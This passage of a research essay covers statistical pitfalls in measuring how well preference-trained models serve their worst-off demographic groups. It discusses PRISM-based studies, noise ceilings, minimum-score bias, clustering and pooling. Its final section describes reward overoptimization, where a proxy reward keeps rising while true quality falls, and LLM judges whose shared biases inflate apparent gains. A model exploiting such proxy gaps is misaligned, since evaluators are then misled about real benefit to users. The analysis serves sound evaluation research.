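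Even a model that knew an annotator's tastes exactly would not score 100%, because people don't always repeat their own judgements. The highest attainable score is the noise ceiling. Suppose an annotator has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with probability $p$, making a slip otherwise. If the annotator sees each pair twice and the slips are independent, the two answers match with probability $a=p^2+(1-p)^2$. The ceiling is therefore

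$$p=\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

Say the members of group X repeat 90% of their choices and those of group Y repeat 70%. Their ceilings are about 95% and 82%. A model that scores 78% with X and 74% with Y has its lowest score with Y, but it is 17 points below the ceiling for X and only 8 below it for Y. (If some pairs are harder than others, the formula gives an upper limit on the ceiling, and anyone who remembers their first answer pushes the estimate up too high. Disagreement between members of a group lowers the group's ceiling further.)

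Calculating this requires repeated comparisons, which PRISM was not designed to collect, but some participants happened to type the same thing more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

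The figure of 44 counts only identical repeats whose scores differed by 15 points or more, because the researchers looked for repeats only among pairs that already differed by that much. It shows that large inconsistencies occur, but calculating how often would also require the number of identical repeats with similar scores. The 20% is a rate, but small differences in the prompts or responses may have justified some of those changes of score.

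Scores can also change without preferences changing. A participant in a bad mood might rate all four responses 30 points lower but still rank them in the same order. Preference accuracy uses only the order within a turn, so neither figure gives its noise ceiling. To estimate that ceiling, researchers would have to show some participants the same set of responses again, ideally days later, and check how often the order changed.

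If inconsistency were much more common in some groups, it could decide which group scores lowest. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the variation in consistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. That is reassuring, although rating harm is a different task from choosing between responses. They also found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average on a 100-point scale, and that leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. In a small group, leaving them out could remove a point of view as well as noise.

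### Training on a representative panel

Sana and colleagues asked whether a model improves when the people who supply its training data resemble the public. They used sortition, the selection by lottery used for citizens' assemblies. They drew by lottery from possible panels of 145 PRISM participants that match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within a tenth of each target. They applied the leximin rule that Sen describes to each person's chance of being on the panel, not to how well the trained model serves that person.

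They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on four selections of data.

| | People | Preference pairs | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | Every pair counts equally |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | Each person counts according to their chance of selection |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | Each panel member counts equally |
| US sample from PRISM | 230 | 9,541 | Every pair counts equally |

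The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The Hard Panel model beat the Full PRISM model 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2 to 63.4) and beat the model trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the Full PRISM model 52.0% of the time (50.6 to 53.4).

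The Soft Panel model's 2-point advantage over the Full PRISM model is the more informative result about representativeness, because the two models learned from the same pairs and only the weights differed. Even so, part of that advantage may come from giving talkative participants less influence. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel objective equals the average Hard Panel objective over all the panels the lottery might draw. Both methods have the same demographic target, so the target alone can't explain why the Hard Panel did so much better.

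Chance in the selection of the 145 people might explain this result, since the researchers trained on only one panel and the confidence intervals don't account for variation between panels. Repetition might also explain it. All the models had the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each of its pairs about 20 times, while the Full PRISM model saw each of its pairs twice. A shorter run cut the 20 repetitions to about 12 and didn't change the ranking. The panel was also less American than its target suggests, with only 56 of its 145 members from PRISM's US study.

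The study reports no scores by group, so it does not show whether the worst-off group gained. The principles come from a public vote, so a model that follows them more closely may be a worse fit for people who voted against them.

### Allowing preferences to vary in strength

Imai and colleagues train a single shared model without using any group labels. Ordinary DPO assumes that all choices depend equally strongly on the difference in reward, which the fixed number $\beta$ expresses. Their method, MixDPO, draws $\beta$ from a distribution and learns the shape of that distribution during training:

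$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\Big]$$

$\Delta r$ measures how much training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Imai and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO lets common but weak preferences outweigh rare but strong ones, which harms under-represented groups.

The formula might also work against a minority. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, for an average of 0.1, and the model gets a pair badly wrong, with $\Delta r=-30$. The loss is 3.05 with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and 1.72 with the mixture, which also reduces the gradient for correcting the pair to about a sixth of its size. This is useful if the annotator made a mistake. But a shared model will also get pairs badly wrong when a minority consistently disagrees with the majority, and the formula can't distinguish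 the two cases.

The researchers measured each group's preference margin, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over the group's pairs. Under ordinary DPO, education groups with few annotators tended to have lower margins than the overall average. On Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, MixDPO matched or exceeded DPO's margin in every PRISM subgroup they examined, by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation.

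Of the three PRISM studies, this one comes closest to showing a gain across groups, but margins can rise without more pairs being ordered correctly. If a group's two pairs have margins of 1 and −1 before training and 4 and −2 afterwards, the average rises from 0 to 1 while accuracy stays at 50%, and the misordered pair gets worse. Imai and colleagues chart the margins but give no number for the lowest group. They tested on 425 examples per dataset, so a subgroup that supplies 3% of the data would have about 13 test examples.

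The paper reports win rates only for all participants together. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's responses with those of a version without preference training. The headline gain on PRISM is 11.2 points, from 51.1% with DPO to 62.3% with MixDPO. The appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0% for what appears to be the same comparison, a gain of 5.3 points. Most of the discrepancy is in the DPO baseline, and the paper does not explain it.

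### A separate reward model for each country

Oh and colleagues do report accuracy for each group. They took an existing reward model, which they treat as a guide to mainstream preferences, and trained a separate copy for each of their seven countries. Their method, SCPO, first drops the pairs on which the mainstream model already agrees with the country's annotators. It then weights each remaining pair by

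$$W=\min\big(e^{(r_+-r_-)/\beta},\,1\big)$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the mainstream model's rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. If it gives the rejected response 1.4 points more and $\beta$ is 1, the pair counts for a quarter. So SCPO looks for pairs on which a country differs from the mainstream and then reduces the influence of those where it differs most. Oh and colleagues intend this as protection against errors and extreme views, and some of the most divergent pairs do contain garbled or offensive responses. A strong and genuine difference gets the same treatment.

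The table gives preference accuracy on held-out PRISM participants, starting from a reward model by OpenAssistant, an open-source project.

| | Chile | South Africa | New Zealand | Australia | Mexico | Israel | Canada | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream model | 54.5 | 64.1 | 56.6 | 59.6 | **51.6** | 63.0 | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary training on the country's pairs | 60.0 | 61.8 | 62.6 | **59.9** | 60.9 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
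| SCPO, tuned | **59.9** | 64.2 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 63.4 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 63.4 |

Training on a country's own data raised the lowest accuracy by about 8 points. SCPO did not raise it further, with a minimum of 59.89% compared with 59.93% for ordinary training. However, the average was 1.3 points higher with SCPO, and the worst-off country changed from Australia to Chile.

When training started from the larger Tülu 3 reward model, Mexico had the lowest accuracy before training (51.6%), after ordinary training (52.2%) and with tuned SCPO (53.6%). In the paper's sensitivity tests, all of Mexico's accuracies are multiples of 1/122, so its test set probably has 122 pairs. Tuned SCPO's 1.4-point gain over ordinary training would then be less than two pairs. A control that reverses SCPO's weighting by emphasising the strongest disagreements reached 53.3%.

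The paper's claim that accuracy rises by "up to 7 points" also rests on Mexico, where an untuned version of SCPO raised accuracy from 60.9% with ordinary training to 67.7%. The difference is about eight of 122 pairs, which would come from about three people at the average of 41 pairs per person that Sana and colleagues found. The error bars reflect only the variation across three training runs with the data in different orders, not how much the result would change with different Mexican participants. The tuned results may be slightly too high, because the paper describes no separate validation data and the tuned settings are those that did best, or nearly best, in tests on the same kind of PRISM accuracy.

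Oh and colleagues also tested the reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, checking how closely the rewards for each answer option matched the shares of people who chose it. They included only four countries, all of which had done well with SCPO on PRISM. The average similarity rose from 83.0 with the mainstream model to 89.7 with SCPO. Australia's score, the lowest of the four under the mainstream model, fell from 82.1 to 81.8.

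## Estimating the lowest group score from small samples

Oh and colleagues probably tested their models on only 122 preference pairs from Mexico, so chance alone could have moved Mexico's score by several points. Chance affects every group's score, but the lowest score tends to be too low because the group at the bottom is often one whose score was lowered by chance.

### A worst-off group that does not exist

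Suppose a model has a true preference accuracy of 65% with each of ten groups, and researchers test it on 100 independent judgements from each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{100}}\approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 points per group. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the researchers should expect a lowest score of about 57.7%. By the same reasoning, the highest score will be about 72.3%. They would then report a gap of almost 15 points between the best-served and worst-served groups, although the model serves all ten equally well.

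The bias grows with the number of groups, and it grows faster if the researchers divide the same data more finely.

| Number of groups | Expected lowest score, 100 judgements per group | Expected lowest score, 1,000 judgements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 5 | 59% | 61% |
| 10 | 58% | 58% |
| 20 | 56% | 52% |
| 50 | 54% | 40% |

If a model's true accuracy is 65% for every group, and there are 50 groups with 20 judgements each, the model appears to do worse than guessing for at least one group. Combining attributes such as age and sex can reveal a poorly served subgroup that the broader groups hide, but the lowest score would usually fall even if no such subgroup existed.

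Small groups are also more likely to come last by chance. If nine of the groups have 100 judgements and the tenth has only 25, the tenth will have the lowest score about 24% of the time, compared with 10% if all were the same size. (It will also come first more often than the others, but nobody writes a paper about that.)

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects the usual measures of inequality between groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and calculated six measures, including the gap between the highest and lowest scores. All six overstated the true differences, and the error increased with the number of groups. For the variance between groups they give an exact result:

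$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\text{average squared standard error}$$

Researchers can therefore estimate the variance in the groups' true scores by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance. In the example with ten groups, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, all of it due to chance, so the estimate is correctly zero.

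The same subtraction casts doubt on the ranking of countries in the study by Oh and colleagues. Before training on a country's own pairs, the seven accuracies ranged from 51.6% to 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If every country had about 122 test pairs, chance alone would produce about the same standard deviation and a lowest score of about 52.6%. The other countries' test sets may have been larger, which would reduce the role of chance, but the pairs came from only a few people per country, which would increase it. So it is quite possible that the model did no worse with Mexicans in general than with Canadians.

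Researchers can check for this by shuffling the group labels among the people, recalculating the lowest score, and repeating this a thousand times. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so their lowest scores show what chance alone produces. In the example, the lowest score would have to be below about 53% to fall outside the range that covers 95% of the shuffles.

### Regression to the mean

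Now suppose the researchers collect 100 new judgements from the group that scored 57.7%, without changing the model. The bad luck that put the group last is unlikely to repeat, so its expected score is 65%, an apparent gain of more than 7 points.

A developer who notices a group's low score, collects more data from that group, retrains the model and tests it on new people will usually see an improvement, even if the retraining did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Testing the original model on the same new people would show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

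Reusing the old test set shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer retrains the baseline with a different random seed, and the two versions' errors on the test pairs have a correlation of 0.5. Only half of the first version's bad luck then carries over to the second, so the baseline's worst-off group appears to gain about 3.7 points from a change that should make no difference.

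### Comparing the lowest scores of two models

Many papers avoid this problem by comparing the lowest score under one model with the lowest score under the other, even if the scores belong to different groups. If both scores are too low by the same amount on average, the errors cancel on average, but the difference between the scores is still very noisy. For example, if all ten groups have a true score of 65% under both models, and each model has its own sample, one model's lowest score will still be at least 5 points higher than the other's in about a fifth of comparisons, and the new model will have the higher score in half of these.

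The lowest scores before and after may also belong to different groups. For example, if group D goes from 57% to 66% and group H from 64% to 60%, with all other groups above 66% throughout, the lowest score rises by 3 points. But the group that was worst off gained 9 points, and the group that is now worst off lost 4. A table of every group's change shows this, which a single "worst-group accuracy" hides.

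The errors don't always cancel. Suppose a baseline scores 60% with one group and 75% with the other nine, and a max-min method brings all ten to 65%, raising the true lowest score by 5 points. Under the baseline, one group is so far behind that it nearly always comes last, so the observed minimum is about right, averaging 59.9%. Under the new model, any of the ten equal groups can come last by chance, and the observed minimum averages 57.7%. The researchers would probably conclude that the method had lowered the worst-off group's score by about 2 points. Noise can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one, and it lowers the observed minimum most for methods that make groups equal.

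### People, prompts and training runs

A score would have been different if researchers had recruited different people, used different prompts or trained the model with a different random seed. Error bars cover only the kinds of variation that the researchers included when calculating them.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same questions, including variation between training runs. Data noise is the variation that comes from which test questions happen to be drawn. In one example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, repeating the test produces the same scores. But another 100 questions could easily change either score by 5 points, so there is no good reason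 to think the second model is better.

In preference data, the people are a further source of data noise. Suppose researchers train a model three times and find that a group's accuracy varies by about 1 point between runs. The standard error over the three runs is 0.6 points. The group's 100 judgements carry a standard error of 4.8 points, and combining the two gives

$$\sqrt{4.8^2+0.6^2}\approx 4.8$$

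Error bars of 0.6 points would make the result look eight times more precise than it is, and a hundred more training runs would shorten the bars without making the result more precise. Oh and colleagues report error bars of this kind.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of prompting models with demographic labels, calculates its intervals by resampling the combinations of model, configuration, task and demographic group. The intervals show how much the results depend on the mix of combinations, but not how they would change with new annotators, because each group's annotators stay the same. The study does allow for some groups having fewer annotators per item, and therefore sparser reference answers.

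Collecting more data of one kind can make error bars more misleading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated an evaluation that used one prompt and one scoring model. As the number of test items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because the intervals shrank while the error from the choice of prompt and scoring model stayed the same size.

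The largest source of variation depends on the study. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated average and prompt wording for under 3%. He recommends running a small pilot that varies everything at once, then spending the rest of the budget on the sources that vary most. For the worst-off group, researchers will often find that they need more people.

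### Effective sample size

The ten-group example assumed independent judgements, but one person's judgements of 40 pairs are not independent. A model predicts some people's tastes more easily than others', so its results for one person's pairs resemble each other.

Let $N$ people judge $m$ pairs each. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single result (right or wrong) and $\rho$ for the correlation between two results from the same person. The variance of one person's average is

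$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

and averaging over $N$ people divides this by $N$. With $n$ independent judgements, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 50 people make 40 judgements each, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 judgements are as precise as 2,000 / 4.9, or about 408, independent ones. The standard errors in a paper that reports them should be 2.2 times larger than the simple formula gives.

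Even a small correlation of 0.1 means that, when the average accuracy is 65%, true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is easy to check in real data. If everybody were equally predictable, the measured accuracies of people with 40 judgements each would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points through chance. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is almost 17 points.

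Collecting more judgements per person soon adds little. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $N/\rho$, so 50 people in this case can never provide more information than 500 independent judgements. Spreading the same 2,000 judgements over 200 people would raise the effective sample size from 408 to about 1,050. *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for short tests. With 250 people, each person had to answer roughly nine items to match the precision of 1,000 people answering one item each.

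In the ten-group example, suppose each group's 100 judgements come from five people who judge 20 pairs each. With the same correlation, each group's effective sample size is 34, the standard error rises from 4.8 to 8.1 points, and the expected lowest score falls from 57.7% to about 52.5%. Groups as small as some countries in PRISM could easily have only five people in a test set.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlations found in the data, so that nobody has to guess $\rho$. With $s_{i,c}$ for result $i$ from person $c$, $\bar{s}$ for the overall average and $n$ for the total number of results, the formula is

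$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

If a person's results tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up before they are squared, which increases the standard error. Miller applied the method to benchmarks that ask several questions about the same text, treating each text as a cluster. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions provided about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions would have.

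When many people rate the same conversations, as in DICES, judgements can be correlated because they come from the same person or because they are about the same conversation. Clustering by person isn't enough, since a few unusual conversations could shift the scores of everybody who rated them.

### How much data a 5-point gain requires

Suppose a method really does raise a group's accuracy from 60% to 65%. Power is the probability that a test detects such a change. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements is

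$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $v$ is the variance of the difference between one result from each model. If the two models have separate samples, $v=0.6\times0.4+0.65\times0.35=0.4675$ and $n$ is 1,468, so each model needs about 1,500 independent judgements from this one group. With 40 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, that means about 180 people per model.

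With the 100 judgements per group in the example, the power is only about 11%. To be significant, the observed difference would have to be at least 13 points, almost three times the real gain. So even if the method works, a study of this size will usually miss the gain, and any estimate that shows a significant gain will be much too large.

Testing both models on the same preference pairs greatly reduces the data needed. The many pairs that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores, so much of the noise cancels. If $d$ is the share of pairs that only one of the models gets right, the variance is $v=d-\delta^2$.

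| Share of pairs that only one model gets right | Judgements needed to detect a rise from 60% to 65% |
|---|---|
| 47% (unrelated errors) | 1,468 |
| 30% | 934 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 306 |

Wang measured this on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, the variance of a paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, roughly half the variance from separate samples. In this example, the number of judgements needed would fall to about 750. Wang expects a larger reduction for very similar models, such as two versions trained from the same starting point. Most tests of max-min methods compare models of this kind.

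Pairing doesn't make judgements from one person independent. It does remove the part of the correlation that comes from some people being hard for both models to predict. What remains is the variation in how much the new model helps different people, so researchers should calculate the clustered standard error from the differences. (Averaging several answers to each question helps further when a language model answers differently each time, but a reward model gives the same response the same score, so there is nothing to average.)

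### Choosing the groups before the test

The simplest remedy for the bias is to name the groups, and ideally the one that the method should help, before looking at the test data. A group chosen in advance was not selected for scoring low in that data, so its score is unbiased. If researchers test several named groups, they still have to correct for the greater chance of a false positive. With six groups, for example, the Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

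Brodkey and colleagues fixed their groups before the final runs and applied the Holm method to the differences between their algorithm and the standard one, which learns a single lottery for everybody. Their algorithm did significantly better for all six groups. They also allowed for the overlap between their 100 training and test splits, which made the standard errors about 3.5 times larger than treating the splits as independent would have. The difference in worst-group distortion between the two algorithms was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25.

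Brodkey and colleagues found the worst group separately in each test split and averaged the results, so their worst-group figures contain the bias described above. The bias is upward here because higher distortion is worse. It probably puts their own algorithm at a disadvantage, because that algorithm leaves the groups closer together. They acknowledge that the intervals take the choice of groups as given.

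Fixing groups in advance can miss a group that researchers haven't thought of. They can instead use half of the data to find the worst-off group and the other half to estimate its score. In the ten-group example, the estimate from the second half averages 65%, which is correct, but its standard error is 6.7 points.

If one group really is worse off, splitting the data gives an estimate of the lowest score that is too high on average. The second half gives an unbiased score for whichever group the researchers picked using the first half, but that group may not be the worst off. Suppose the worst-off group's true score is 60% and the others stay at 65%. With 50 judgements per group, researchers pick the right group only about 26% of the time, and the estimate from the second half averages 63.7%, which is 3.7 points too high. The ordinary minimum over all the data averages 56.5%, which is 3.5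 points too low.

### Intervals for the lowest score

An ordinary 95% interval around the lowest score misses the true value too often. In the ten-group example, it would miss the true value of 65% about one time in five, instead of one time in twenty. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) shows the same problem for the highest result, in a simulation of policies that all have no effect. The policy with the best result looked effective, and its interval contained the true value less often than it should have.

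Researchers often calculate intervals with the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from their data with replacement and measuring how much the result varies. Because judgements from the same person are correlated, researchers should draw people at random and include all of each person's judgements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests for changes in model behaviour, similarly draws questions at random and includes all of each question's paraphrases.

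This works well for a single group or for the paired difference between two models, if there are enough people. A group of four people allows only 35 different samples, which is too few to represent the variation between people.

But resampling fails for the minimum itself. The observed scores already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more. In the ten-group example, the resampled minimum averages 54.6%, further from 65% than the observed 57.7%. Lum and colleagues found the same problem with the variance between groups. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups with identical true scores, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance in 1,000 attempts. Subtracting the usual correction from each resample didn't help, because it removes only one of the two sources of noise. When they corrected for both, the intervals contained the true value 99.7%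 of the time. They developed this correction for the variance, so researchers can't simply apply it to the lowest score.

A safer method is to calculate intervals that are likely to contain the true scores of all groups at once. For ten groups, the Bonferroni version uses 2.81 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. If all ten intervals contain their true scores, the true minimum lies between the lowest lower end and the lowest upper end. When the lowest observed score is 57.7%, that range is typically about 44% to 72%, which is too wide to detect most of the gains that papers report.

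*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for every group simultaneously. It rescales them to keep them useful for small groups, which makes the bounds for the largest groups looser.

Other methods try to narrow the interval by focusing on the selected group. Most of this research is about selecting the best option, such as the best treatment in a trial, but it applies equally to selecting the worst. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains one approach, by Andrews and colleagues, which uses the distribution of the selected score given that it was the highest. The resulting intervals are correct for the selected option, but they can become infinitely long when several options have similar scores, as in the ten-group example. A hybrid version avoids this by combining the approach with a simultaneous interval.

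Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the selection, which shortens the intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that random selection can mean choosing a worse candidate. Bakshi and colleagues report that their method selects almost as well as it would without the randomness. Using it to find the worst-off group would give a more precise score, but the group selected might be only the second or third worst off.

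All these methods rely on approximations that work less well in tiny groups. In simulations for clinical AI, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% of the time in groups of 200. If a model gets 10 out of 10 judgements right, the standard formula also gives an absurd interval of zero width at 100%. For the same result, Wilson's formula, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for its subgroups, gives a range from 72% to 100%.

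Researchers could leave out small groups. *meval* (2025), a set of statistical tools for analysing model performance, lets users set a minimum group size. Leaving out small groups makes the lowest score more stable, but Lum and colleagues warn that it may further marginalise already marginalised people. A claim about the worst-off group is weak if the analysis leaves out the groups most likely to be badly served.

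### Partial pooling

With little data, a group's own average is unbiased but noisy, while the average over everyone is stable but ignores any real differences. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, study estimates that lie between these two. The simplest version gives group $g$ the estimate

$$\hat{\mu}_g=w_g\,y_g+(1-w_g)\,\bar{y},\qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_g^2}$$

where $y_g$ is the group's observed score, $\bar{y}$ the overall average, $s_g$ the group's standard error and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true scores across groups. Large groups have small standard errors and mostly keep their own scores. Small groups move most of the way to the average.

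When the ten groups are equal, $\tau$ is zero and every group gets an estimate close to 65%, so no group falsely stands out as worst off. Suppose instead that nine groups have a true score of 65% and the tenth has 55%. The average is 64%, $\tau$ is about 3.2 points, and the weight on a group's own score is about 0.3. If the tenth group's observed score matches its true score, partial pooling raises its estimate from 55% to about 61%. Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average across the ten groups, but it makes the tenth group's serious problem look mild.

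Estimating $\tau$ is also difficult with only ten groups. Researchers can subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, as Lum and colleagues do, but the result is imprecise and sometimes negative. When it is negative, they usually set $\tau$ to zero, which means assuming that no group is worse off than any other.

Khodak and colleagues improve on the simple version by using what groups have in common. Their method treats the score of young women, for example, as the sum of an overall level, an effect of being young, an effect of being a woman, and an effect specific to the combination. It estimates from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be. The estimated score for young women then moves towards those of other women and other young people, as well as towards the overall average. The method matched strong alternatives in all their tests and did clearly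 better in some tests that combined several attributes. It can also use results from other organisations that tested the same model, which helped in every setting they tried.

Pooling still doesn't help estimate the score of a small group, such as young women, whose problem is specific to the combination, because other women and other young people don't share it. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups if researchers state its assumptions. They also ask for each group's size and the uncertainty of its score. For a claim about the worst-off group, it makes sense to print the unpooled score and its interval next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much of any increase in the group's score comes from other groups' data.

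## When a reward model or language model does the scoring

Detecting a 5-point gain can take hundreds of independent judgements from one group, and few researchers can afford that for every group. Many use a model to score responses instead. This may be a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to choose the better response or predict how a given group would rate a response. The evaluation is circular if the scoring model also supplied the training labels or reward, or is closely related to the model that did. The worst-off group's score can then rise even if nobody in the group is better served.

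### Four degrees of circularity

| What produces the score | What a higher score shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward used in training | The optimisation worked | Any error in the reward |
| A second reward model trained on the same people's judgements | The gain doesn't depend on one reward model's accidental errors | Anything unusual about those people or their judgements |
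| The LLM judge that produced the training labels | The trained model has learned the judge's tastes | Any difference between the judge's tastes and the group's |
| An LLM judge from a related model family | The gain carries over to another model | Tastes that related models share |

Scoring with the training reward is still a sensible first check. If the lowest group reward didn't rise, the method failed at its own objective, and there is no point in paying people to test it. Srewa and colleagues' federated studies come close to reusing the training reward, since one model's predictions of survey answers are used to compute both the rewards and the final scores.

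A second reward model can reveal errors that come from the first one's random starting point or architecture, but not errors in the data they share. If five people represent a group and three of them happen to like bullet points, both models will learn that the group likes bullet points. Training the second model on different members of the group would help, if there are enough of them.

When the judge model also produced the preference labels, as GPT-4 did in part of the work by Chakraborty and colleagues, any bias in how it represents a group's preferences can affect both the labels and the scores. Using another company's model as the judge reduces this problem by an unknown amount, because developers train on overlapping web text and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models.

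If people supplied the labels and an unrelated model does the judging, the evaluation isn't circular, but the judge can still be wrong more often about some groups than others.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) provides the classic evidence against evaluating a model with the same reward used to train it. Gao and colleagues used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers, and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its preference labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with both models. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

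One of their methods samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is again the divergence from the reference model. $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. In tests with a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and a fixed amount of data, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get.

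The true score may peak at a different point for each group, which matters for a max-min claim. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for two groups, but $\beta$ is 0.1 for the majority and 0.2 for a minority whose reward model had less data to learn from. The majority's true score peaks at $d=5$ and the minority's at $d=2.5$. If the developer stops at $d=4$, the majority's score is 2.4 and still rising, while the minority's has dropped from its peak of 1.25 to 0.8. The two proxy rewards could both be close to 4, and a researcher looking only at those would conclude that the groups had gained equally.

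These numbers are invented, and the gold model was also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how soon real people would notice a decline. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model. For small groups, the important question is how far a model can safely move for a given set of preference data. The paper points out that earlier research mostly took the reward model as given and didn't ask this question.

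### Random errors and shared errors

Now suppose the judge is independent of the training but imperfect. A new model's true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response to a baseline's, is 60% in both the majority and the minority. The judge agrees with members of the majority 80% of the time and with members of the minority 65% of the time. If its errors are random, the measured win rate is

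$$m=a\,w+(1-a)(1-w)$$

where $w$ is the true win rate and $a$ the rate of agreement. For the majority this gives $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$, and for the minority $0.65\times0.6+0.35\times0.4=53\%$. The researchers would report a gap of 3 points that doesn't exist.

Random errors pull every win rate toward 50%, especially where the judge is less accurate. If the true win rate were 40% in both groups, the measured rates would be 44% for the majority and 47% for the minority, so the minority would seem better served. A true gain of 10 points would be measured as 6 points for the majority and 3 for the minority, so a judge of this kind will tend to understate how much a max-min method helped the people it was designed for.

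Shared errors can turn a loss into a win, whereas random errors can't as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Suppose the new model is no better for the minority than the baseline, with a true win rate of 50%, and the judge again agrees with the minority 65% of the time, so it is wrong in 35% of comparisons. If half of these errors favour each model, the measured win rate is 50%, which is correct. If 25 points of the 35 favour the new model and 10 favour the baseline, the measured rate is 65%. The judge agrees with the group equally often in both cases, so reporting that a judge "agrees with humans 65% of the time" isn't enough to establish whether the gain is real.

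When the judge and the training signal share biases, training is likely to make the judge's errors mostly favour the tuned model. For example, if both overrate long answers, tuning will produce long answers, which the judge will then overrate. A check of the judge on ordinary responses from before training may therefore not hold afterwards, so researchers should check it on the responses they are comparing.

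A judge's error about one group can inflate the measured gain for that group alone. Suppose a judge scores very formal answers too highly for older people, and the same judge produced the training labels for that group. The trained model becomes more formal when told that the user is old, and the judge's scores rise sharply for older users but not for young ones, though real older users see no benefit.

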